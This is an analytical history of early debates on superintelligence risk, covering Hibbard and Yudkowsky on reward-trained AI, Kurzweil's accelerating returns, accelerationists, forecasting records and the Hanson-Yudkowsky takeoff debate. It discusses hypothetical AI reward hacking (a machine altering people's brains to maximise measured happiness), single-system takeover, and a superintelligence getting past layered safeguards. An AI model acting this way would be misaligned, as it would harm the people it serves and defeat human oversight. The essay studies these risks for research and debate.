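The quarrel resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was co-editing. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 article and asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", an example much like the better-known machine that makes paperclips. He compared the machine to a neural network that, in a possibly apocryphal story, the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without.

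In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He argued that Yudkowsky's example required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. On the lists, Hibbard added that he had never proposed using a neural network like the Army's. He asked Yudkowsky whether he meant that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence or that it could not produce friendliness.

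Yudkowsky's point was about friendliness. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling person, but he doubted that it would *classify* them as people hoped. In his example, trainers show a young machine fifteen pictures, marking three human smiles "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car "minus". Later, as a superintelligence, it comes across eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces. The rules "human smiles are plus" and "anything shaped like a smile is plus" both fit all fifteen training pictures, and they differ only on the smiley faces. Each smiley face could be classified either way, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to sort them, all consistent with the training pictures.

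Making the machine more intelligent does not remove the ambiguity, because the machine has no reason to regard its own rule as a mistake. As Yudkowsky put it, "The AI *is* the code." A person might read a faulty program and see what its author meant, but a machine that runs on the program follows it as written. Its trainers could correct it if it made smiley faces while they were still in charge, but it would not yet have the power to make them.

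Hibbard answered that people agree very widely about what a human being is, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. He had proposed a similar design in 2004, in which one process learned to recognise happiness, subject to people's agreement, and another learned how to bring it about. This deals with the fifteen pictures, because the machine can keep asking about new cases. Yudkowsky thought it only moved the problem, because the machine might count tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. When Hibbard listed six conditions for a fair test, such as averaging happiness across people so that the machine would gain nothing by increasing their number, Yudkowsky compared them to rearranging deck chairs.

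Yudkowsky was right about the logic, since the ability to tell two things apart doesn't determine which of them a system will value. But as Hibbard pointed out, Yudkowsky had not shown how likely the failure was. Even if the training examples allow a wrong rule, a capable learner might not choose it, and a doubtful story about one primitive network is little evidence that it would.

Hibbard also thought it unfair to quote an idea he had since revised. Yudkowsky offered him a footnote and said that he himself would have to put up with it if someone quoted his *Creating Friendly AI* as an example of what not to do. Five years after publishing it, Yudkowsky could not think of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct.

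In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded an error, though not the one Yudkowsky had alleged in 2006. He wrote that the machine would increase its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and called the smiley-face argument "moot".

In this scenario the machine correctly identifies who is human and who is happy. Suppose it can raise people's satisfaction from 5 to 7 out of 10 through years of patient work on their health, jobs and friendships, or to 10 by altering their brains. If it values only satisfaction, it will alter their brains. Better recognition would keep the machine from accepting counterfeits, but it would not prevent this choice. Yudkowsky's 2003 remark about a euphoria drug came close to this point, and he might have persuaded Hibbard sooner by saying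 more about the drug and less about the mannequins.

### Who would choose the machine's values?

Hibbard cared at least as much about politics. Hibbard (2003) called the Institute's neglect of the political process a "fundamental error" in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which he posted to SL4 on 9 May. Yudkowsky had predicted in *Creating Friendly AI* that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He trusted the most advanced projects because he thought they would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make AI friendly.

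Hibbard answered that the owners of the most powerful computers, not the researchers, would choose the AIs' values. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. A company would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power. A researcher with a breakthrough would publish it, sell it or lose it to the state. Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force the owners to protect everyone else.

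Yudkowsky replied the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, he wrote, and the real danger was that someone would do it by accident. He thought anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that represented the whole species. Someone who lacked that knowledge would get an unintended result whatever they asked for, so people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

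He also doubted that rules could help, because he thought no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to write them themselves. He allowed that powerful programs that could not rapidly improve themselves might be a matter for ordinary politics, but they were not the kind of AI that worried him. Goertzel suggested that much of the disagreement stemmed from different views about the speed of takeoff, since inspectors and courts need time to act. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity.

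Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help, which he said no previous advocate of regulation had managed to do. Hibbard, who admitted he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement, produced a draft three days later. It covered any learning machine that could perform at least 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 25 times the speed of the large Japanese supercomputer he gave as an example. Human happiness would have to be the machine's only initial reward. In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build one. Powerful chips would stop working if someone joined too many of them together without a certificate. Treaties would extend the system abroad, with inspectors like those who monitor nuclear programmes. A looser version would license private projects and place inspectors in their design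 teams.

The draft was specific, as the challenge required, but its rules had flaws. Hibbard guessed that chips would stop improving at around 10¹² operations per second. A single high-end AI chip can now do more than 10¹⁵ of the low-precision operations that AI systems use, so one chip would exceed his limit. The draft would also have required the reward that he later admitted was a mistake. Yudkowsky noticed this at once. He said that Hibbard had just demonstrated how democracy's known "bugs" would get people killed, and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and left readers to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Institute.

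These faults count against writing a particular design into law before anyone knows that it works, but they don't address Hibbard's main point, that the owners would set the values. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone able to master the art of Friendly AI would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or power. His reply depended on this guess about character, but a company might learn to control an AI well without its directors becoming any wiser. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from large organisations with enormous computers, as Hibbard expected.

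### Humanity's extrapolated wishes

A year later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to choose a machine's values that nobody would need to fight over. He wanted the programmers to leave out their own ideals and give the machine a procedure for working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. A patient who unknowingly asks for a medicine she is allergic to does not really want it, and a good doctor will give her something else. The machine would do something similar for the whole species. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and would not act at all if it could not find enough agreement.

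Yudkowsky gave the same answer to designs like Hibbard's. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that the "good guys" do not build an AI around a bag of things the programmers happen to like, whether libertarianism, socialism or "making people happy".

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought this was an improvement but doubted that the wishes would ever converge. He argued that a prediction of what people would come to want is a spread of possible futures, and that there might be no single set of wishes that holds across all of them. He also pointed out that the plan relied on the machine to recognise people and their feelings, for example when they screamed, although Yudkowsky mocked other designs for relying on much the same ability. This criticism is fair, because a machine that extrapolates wishes has to learn from examples what a person is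 and what counts as a wish, and Yudkowsky's argument about the fifteen pictures applies to that learning too.

Hibbard's objection based on Gödel's theorem is weaker. The Institute hoped to prove that a machine's goals would stay the same as it rewrote itself. Hibbard pointed out that any consistent formal system powerful enough to express arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove. But the Institute needed to prove only one property of one design, and Gödel's theorem does not show that this property is unprovable.

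His political objection was harder to answer. If the machine found too little agreement and declined to act, nothing would stop Google, IBM or the Defense Department from building a different one. Even if the Institute succeeded first, he expected the US government to take over the project. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, was threatened with prison if he publicised his work.

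In May 2006, Hibbard asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006) whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world "before governments have time to react". If not, he wanted to know how anyone would enforce the Institute's design without government action.

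## The hopeful view: Kurzweil's readers, singularity forums and accelerationists

In his question, Hibbard assumed that whoever built the first superintelligence could take power from everyone else. Far more people learned of superintelligence through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected no such seizure of power. He thought machine intelligence would spread through ordinary products that people would buy, wear and eventually put inside their heads. In this frame, superintelligence is mainly a promise. The problems are illness, ageing and the limits of the brain, and the remedy is more technology soon.

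### Accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that people expect the future to be much like the present. He argued that each technology helps people build the next, so the pace of change keeps rising. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

A short calculation comes close to that figure. If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, and each decade is counted at its final pace, the first decade brings 2 × 10 = 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240. The century's total is 20 + 40 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years. (Counting each decade at its opening pace would halve this.) Someone who had lived through the first two decades would have seen 60 years of progress, about 0.3 per cent of the total, and might easily conclude that nothing unusual was happening.

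Nearly everything here depends on the doubling. Kurzweil had long records of the falling cost of computation, but nobody has an agreed unit for a year of progress in medicine or law. Hanson had made much the same complaint about Vinge. Individual technologies also level off. Kurzweil answered that a long exponential curve consists of many S-shaped ones, each starting as the last flattens, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. That describes the past well enough, but it doesn't guarantee that there will always be a successor.

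### Merging with the machines

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) took the argument to a much wider public. It divides history into six epochs. In the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, "The Universe Wakes Up". On the book's website, Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then far surpass it, while tiny robots in people's bodies and brains would extend their lives and make them more intelligent. He expected human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

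Kurzweil told the blog Science Cheerleader that after the singularity people would be unable to follow technological change "unless you merge with the intelligent technology we are creating". If so, the horizon that Vinge described as an opaque wall would block only people who declined to merge.

Both ideas make it harder to picture a machine taking over. On a smooth curve, this year's best system is only somewhat better than last year's, so rivals are never far behind. If people merge with their machines, there is no separate party to dominate them. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018), Kurzweil also held that an open free market gives the best chance of keeping AI in line with human interests.

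The merger would still leave engineers with the problem that Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about. If machine intelligence far exceeds the human level, as Kurzweil expected, the original brain will supply only a small share of the combined mind, and the part engineers added will largely determine what the combined person wants. If human-level machines arrive years before safe brain implants, people will also have to live alongside separate machines in the meantime.

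Some optimists' hopes did not depend on humanity surviving in anything like its present form. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of early predictions, Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec said that robots could be as smart as people by 2040 and would eventually "render us extinct in our present form". He called this the best thing people could hope for. Moravec thought of robots as humanity's children, and someone who expected the same events but felt no such kinship would call them a catastrophe.

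Pueyo, an ecologist, tested the trust in markets with a thought experiment. Engineers have already learned to give AI whatever goals they choose, and governments leave markets alone. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the others. Roughly,

earnings kept = output − wages − payments to investors − depreciation − taxes,

so competition favours firms that shrink every deduction. Wages fall to subsistence, or to nothing where machines are cheaper. Firms with no shareholders to pay then drive out firms that have them, so the rich lose too. Pueyo leaves out regulation by design, which makes this an extreme case. Still, no single machine dominates anyone in it, and people do badly all the same.

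### A website, a stage and a school

The forum on Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, was called MindX. The Extropians noticed the site at once. *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, a message from early 2001, reproduces his explanation that forecasters overestimate what can be achieved in the short term because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate what can be achieved in the long term because they ignore exponential growth. Unlike SL4, Kurzweil's site suited visitors with no prior interest in cryonics or shock levels.

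Kurzweil also broadened the term "Singularitarian", which people on the mailing lists had used for activists. In *The Singularity Is Near* it means anyone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life".

Kurzweil's readers and the Singularity Institute's supporters met at the Singularity Summits, which the Institute held from 2006 to 2012. Speakers at the first, at Stanford in May 2006, included Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and a sceptic, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Kurzweil later founded Singularity University with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The university charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training in exponential technologies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

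A Science Cheerleader reader asked Kurzweil whether exponential trends need help. A university to hasten these trends seems pointless if they are a law of nature. But if they only sum up the decisions of inventors and investors, those decisions could change, and nobody can read the date of the singularity off a chart.

### Three schools of singularity

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

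| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies in advance | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future stranger than most science fiction | The future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
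| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one other, so AI races to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

He pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who uses the steady improvement of computer chips to describe the year 2099 is predicting what minds far smarter than their own will do, which is impossible if the strong event horizon claim is true. They are also assuming that progress will stay on the old curve after those minds take over the research, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim. These two claims also conflict with each other, because if nobody can predict anything about superhuman minds, nobody can predict that they will improve themselves at a runaway pace.

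Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* implies a much faster transition than Kurzweil's smooth curve. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AIs do the research, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the halving version of Good's argument. The first takes two years, so the total never passes four. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, the singularity would come by 2033 under Yudkowsky's assumptions. People would then have at most four years to adjust, instead of the sixteen they would have if it came in 2045, Kurzweil's date.

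Yudkowsky was annoyed by people who mashed the three together into "Singularity paste", and more annoyed by those who had heard of none of them and dismissed the whole subject as "geek religion".

### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Ben Goertzel had been the Singularity Institute's director of research and shared most of its premises, but he was trying to build general AI himself and thought the Institute's warnings were overblown. In October 2010 he published a blog essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "scary idea" was that anyone who built advanced AI without something close to a proof of its safety would very likely end the human race.

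Goertzel complained that he could not find a full written argument that building advanced AI would probably end in disaster, so he reconstructed one. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are fragile, so a machine with nearly the right ones might still go badly wrong, and if it rapidly improved itself, nobody could stop it. He replied that engineers would build particular AIs and teach them among people, not pick minds at random. He expected to learn more about the ethics of AIs from early systems than from theory alone.

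This is a sound reply to the premise about random minds. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's example of the fifteen pictures. There, the trainers choose and teach the machine, but they can judge it only by its behaviour, and several different goals would produce the same behaviour.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began by agreeing that general AI was likely that century, that it might destroy humanity, and that it could be the best thing ever to happen to people if they handled it wisely. They then argued about whether a goal can be stupid. In his own work, Goertzel treated intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals, whatever those goals were, but he felt that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos".

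Muehlhauser answered that making Mickey Mouse images was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's goals, and that a machine with that goal could pursue it very intelligently. By the definition of intelligence they had both accepted, Muehlhauser was right. Goertzel could have claimed instead that the methods engineers actually use to produce intelligence seldom produce goals like that one. Evidence about trained machines, but not a definition, could support or refute that claim.

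Goertzel (2015) put his objection most clearly in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name. He accepted that the arguments for disaster had some logical foundation, but thought they showed only that the worst cases were possible, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky often discussed those cases as if they were likely. He also thought that both men mistook the dangers of one design, a machine that maximises a fixed reward, for dangers of AI in general. He preferred to see intelligence as "open-ended", with a mind that keeps reorganising itself, including its goals, as it interacts with its surroundings. Such a mind would not be a single-minded paperclip maker, but its goals could change so that it gradually stopped caring about people.

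The review also reports Bostrom's answer that if human-level AI would probably lead to disaster, even a 1 per cent chance that it is near deserves careful attention. This is a persuasive case for research. But Bostrom's readers also drew conclusions about who should be allowed to build AI. Goertzel's distinction matters more there, because heavy restrictions have drawbacks and a mere possibility does not show that they are justified. Goertzel particularly disliked the suggestion that it might be best for a small elite to develop advanced AI in secret.

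### From r/singularity to the accelerationists

Reddit's r/singularity, small for most of its first decade, grew to more than three million members after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its members welcome new models, argue about when superintelligence will arrive, and look forward to longer lives and less work. They also worry about losing their jobs and about who will own the AI systems. In a forum this large, the most popular posts are a poor guide to what most members think.

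By 2025, some users who found r/singularity too gloomy had moved to r/accelerate, which bans people who want to slow AI down. Yudkowsky's Singularitarian mailing list had a similar rule in 1999.

The newer forum shares its slogan with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that its pseudonymous founders started on Twitter in 2022. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and whose members have long worried about AI. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified the best-known founder, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and had a new chip company, Extropic.

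Verdon argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy. He saw life and markets as examples, and AI as the next step. Even if the physics is right, it gives people no reason to help, because thermodynamics also favours things people try to prevent, such as rust.

The investor Marc Andreessen relied more on Kurzweil. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 called on people to deliberately speed up technology to make sure the law of accelerating returns is fulfilled. This implies, in answer to the Science Cheerleader reader, that the law does need help. Andreessen also argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder.

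Accelerationists mostly feared dominance by people rather than by AI. They worried that a government or a few large companies would use safety rules to keep powerful AI for themselves, and they wanted many competing AIs instead. Hibbard had also warned that the owners would choose the machines' values, but he concluded that governments should regulate the machines. In Pueyo's thought experiment, competition causes the damage, so more competitors would not help.

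### The Extropians meet again

In January 2026, Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky, all veterans of the Extropians list, debated AI online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate from the transhumanist side, as its writer acknowledges.

Max More stressed the danger of *not* building advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might prevent it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 per cent of the population. On the generous assumption that a friendly superintelligence would save them all, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent and that a year's work would reduce it to 45 should therefore wait. Someone who thinks it is half a per cent should not, because no delay could reduce it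 by enough. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept more delay. More's argument is therefore good if the danger is small, but Yudkowsky denies that it is.

Other speakers defended the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, which relies on several imperfect safeguards. If each of three safeguards stops 90 per cent of failures, and they fail independently, only one failure in a thousand gets through. But the safeguards might not fail independently if a superintelligence were looking for a way past all three, so the real figure could be much worse. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, although in 1999 he had planned to evade any law that restricted AI.

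Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, but "We're not aligned." The Mindplex writer took this to suggest that people and AIs could also live with their differences, through trade and mutual concessions. But people who disagree can usually live together partly because none of them can overpower all the rest, and because each has something the others want. A superintelligence might be able to overpower everyone else, or might have no use for anything people could offer it.

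### How the forecasts have fared

In 1995 seven Extropians, among them Nick Szabo and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids, neither of which existed at the end of 2026. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky put the singularity in 2021, though he wrote that he would like to bring it about sooner. The host of Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More* joined the Extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s and used to find its timelines unrealistically optimistic, but recent AI has made him far more hopeful.

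Kurzweil gave critics more to check because he published long lists of dated predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009 and 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers grade 172 of the predictions for 2009. They judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers put those figures at 30 and 57 per cent. In one of his own counts, Kurzweil was right on 127 of 147 predictions, or 86 per cent. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put his accuracy at 7 per cent.

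Some of this spread comes from how graders divide passages into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 drivers would use "intelligent roads", mainly for long journeys, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer counted this as two predictions, marking the one about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. A grader who treated the passage as a single prediction might have marked it false.

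Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of them, they judged more than half clearly false. They all rejected his forecast that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye. One of Armstrong's readers noticed that Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware and biology, and that few people in 1999 would have believed his forecast that neural networks would be widely used. This matters for the hopeful view because much of what it promises, such as longer lives and robots in the bloodstream, depends on biology and hardware.

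Recent forecasts of AI have mostly underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly.

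Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. He expected it to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium problems. Todd reported that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026, though the result had not yet been formally validated, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

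He traced part of his error to misreading the curve, since a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Kurzweil had been warning since 2001 against projecting exponential growth as a straight line. If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in one period, someone who expects two more points each period will forecast 12 per cent four periods later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will forecast 64.

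Faster progress is good news only for people who expect it to end well, and it gives those who fear superintelligence less time to prepare. It also hasn't yet changed everything the optimists expected. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. Hanson had asked in 1998 why much faster computers had done so little for economic growth, and judging by the growth figures, his question still applied.

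## Would one system outrun all others? The 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias

Even if machines greatly sped up progress, everyone's machines might improve together, or one project might leave all the others behind. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, with contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" was slang for an AI's sudden burst of self-improvement.

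Bostrom had already called the outcome they had in mind a singleton, meaning a single agent or coalition with effective control over the whole world. A singleton could be a machine or a world government, and it need not be cruel. Yudkowsky reminded Hanson that a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if it didn't go around killing people or telling them what to do. The reasons for expecting a hostile singleton come from a separate argument about what machines with very different goals would all want.

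The argument that AI will produce a singleton has four steps. An AI that can improve its own design makes faster and faster progress. One project reaches that stage before the others. Its lead grows until no rival can resist it. Whoever or whatever controls the project then uses the lead to impose its goals. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴).

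Some project has to be ahead, but its lead need not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. But its bombs did not help it design better bombs, whereas a self-improving AI might widen its own lead. Much of the debate was therefore about how fast such a lead could grow and whether rivals could keep up by copying.

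### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its main improvements secret and go on improving the tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

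The next day Hanson described a real team that had come close to trying it. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that besides a few key ideas, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to manage alone what Engelbart's team could not.

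Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far ahead the winner of a technological race finishes. The gap tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It tends to be small when competitors buy from each other, use the same standards or can find out what the others are doing. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily. Britain industrialised first, for example, but mechanics emigrated and foreigners copied its machines.

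Yudkowsky accepted all of these conditions and added several more. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools made some of his team's work easier, but the team still had the same brains. An AI that rewrote its own software would become a better programmer and could use that skill on the next rewrite.

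The two cases do differ in this way, but that does not refute Hanson's point. Even a brilliant programmer may need to run thousands of experiments to find thousands of small insights, and the experiments take computers and time.

### Growth rates, replicators and apes

Hanson based his forecast on the history of growth. He counted perhaps four times when much faster growth had begun: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern continued, the next change would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson expected this rapid growth to involve a whole economy of firms and machines trading with each other.

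On 18 November Hanson identified his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky objected, as he had to Kurzweil's curves, that an old trend need not continue once much faster minds take over the research. He admitted that he could use his method to predict that progress should speed up, but not by how much. Hanson estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series would not continue roughly as before.

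Yudkowsky used the first self-copying molecule as an example of a break in history that no trend would have predicted. For nine billion years before it, a star that burned longer than its neighbours did nothing to make the next star burn longer. Once molecules could copy themselves with occasional errors, each success became the starting point for further improvements. The example shows that such breaks can happen, but gives little idea of how often they do or whether AI will cause one.

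A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, yet humans have walked on the Moon and largely decide where chimpanzees survive. Yudkowsky concluded that a fairly modest change in design can bring an enormous gain in power. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) adds that if each gain in intelligence were far harder than the last, evolution should have taken much longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not take ten times as long, though Yudkowsky called this version of the history "incredibly oversimplified".

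The same history can also support Hanson. A person who grew up alone would not build a rocket, or even invent the wheel. Much of humanity's advantage comes from language and teaching, which let millions of people add to what others have learned. Humans came to dominate other species without any one person coming to dominate everyone else.

In later posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI projects would trade know-how. Hanson expected developers to specialise and share what their systems had learned, so a project that kept everything to itself would fall behind. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could use much of each other's knowledge. He also thought that an AI able to improve itself would have little need to buy improvements from others.

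### A simple model of the disagreement

A simple equation, offered only as an illustration, makes it easier to see what depends on what. Let *I* be an AI project's capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *k* · *I*^*a*, with *I*(0) = 1 and *k* = 0.5 a year.

The exponent *a* describes how much a more capable AI helps to produce the next improvement. If *a* is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If *a* is less than 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and if *a* is more than 1, the reverse is true.

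After four years, *I* is 4 when *a* is 0.5 and about 7.4 when *a* is 1. When *a* is 1.5, *I* becomes infinite at exactly four years. Nothing physical can do that, so some limit not included in the equation, such as the supply of electricity, would have to slow the growth first. The exponent plays the same role as the ratio *r* in Good's argument, since each doubling of *I* takes 2^(1−*a*) times as long as the one before, or about 0.71 times as long when *a* is 1.5.

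Now suppose that a second project follows the same path six months behind.

| *a* | Leader after 1 year | Leader after 2 years | Leader after 3.9 years | Follower after 3.9 years | Ratio after 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 1,600 | 44 | 36 |

If *a* is 1, the leader stays permanently at 1.28 times the follower's level. If *a* is 1.5, a six-month head start eventually becomes overwhelming. But after one year the three versions of the leader differ by less than 15 per cent, so an observer with imprecise measurements could not tell which value of *a* applied. Even after two years, the leader with *a* at 1.5 is only at 1.6 times its follower's level.

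Leaks of know-how would also shrink the lead considerably. If copying kept the follower one month behind instead of six, it would stand at about 476 after 3.9 years, and the leader would be 3.4 times ahead instead of 36. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires both a high value of *a* and a leader that can keep its methods secret, at least for the last few months. Hanson could be right that no single system would dominate, even if he was wrong about *a*.

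The model leaves out how capability turns into power. A system at 1,600 might be able to design weapons that no one else could build, but it would still need factories or people to make them. *I* also has no natural unit, so no one can tell from the ratio alone when a lead is decisive.

### Yudkowsky's three cases and Christiano's slower takeoff

By 2013, Yudkowsky regarded the size of the returns as an open research problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite in which each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down, only because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough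 to produce the same 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew enough about his materials to calculate this beforehand, but nobody can do the same for AI.

Yudkowsky then described three cases, which correspond loosely to values of *a* well below 1, about 1 and above 1. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement soon stalls. In an "intelligence combustion", the world economy contributes far more to AI research than any one AI does, so growth speeds up gradually and everywhere. He roughly attributed this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI reinvests its gains in its own software and hardware, which humans have never been able to do with their brains. He wanted each side to say which historical observations would prove it wrong, a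 kind of test that was rare in the 2008 debate.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, defined a slow takeoff in his 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds* as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster growth than any in economic history.

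Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be very valuable. Many projects will compete to build it, so no single project is likely to find a huge gain that everyone else has overlooked. He answered the comparison with apes by arguing that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for their skill at technology, so a few changes that happened to help could make an enormous difference. Engineers, however, deliberately look for useful abilities and should find the easy gains early. This is a strong argument against a jump from nearly powerless to all-powerful, but a weaker one against a fast finish, because the equation also gives a gradual start when *a* is 1.5.

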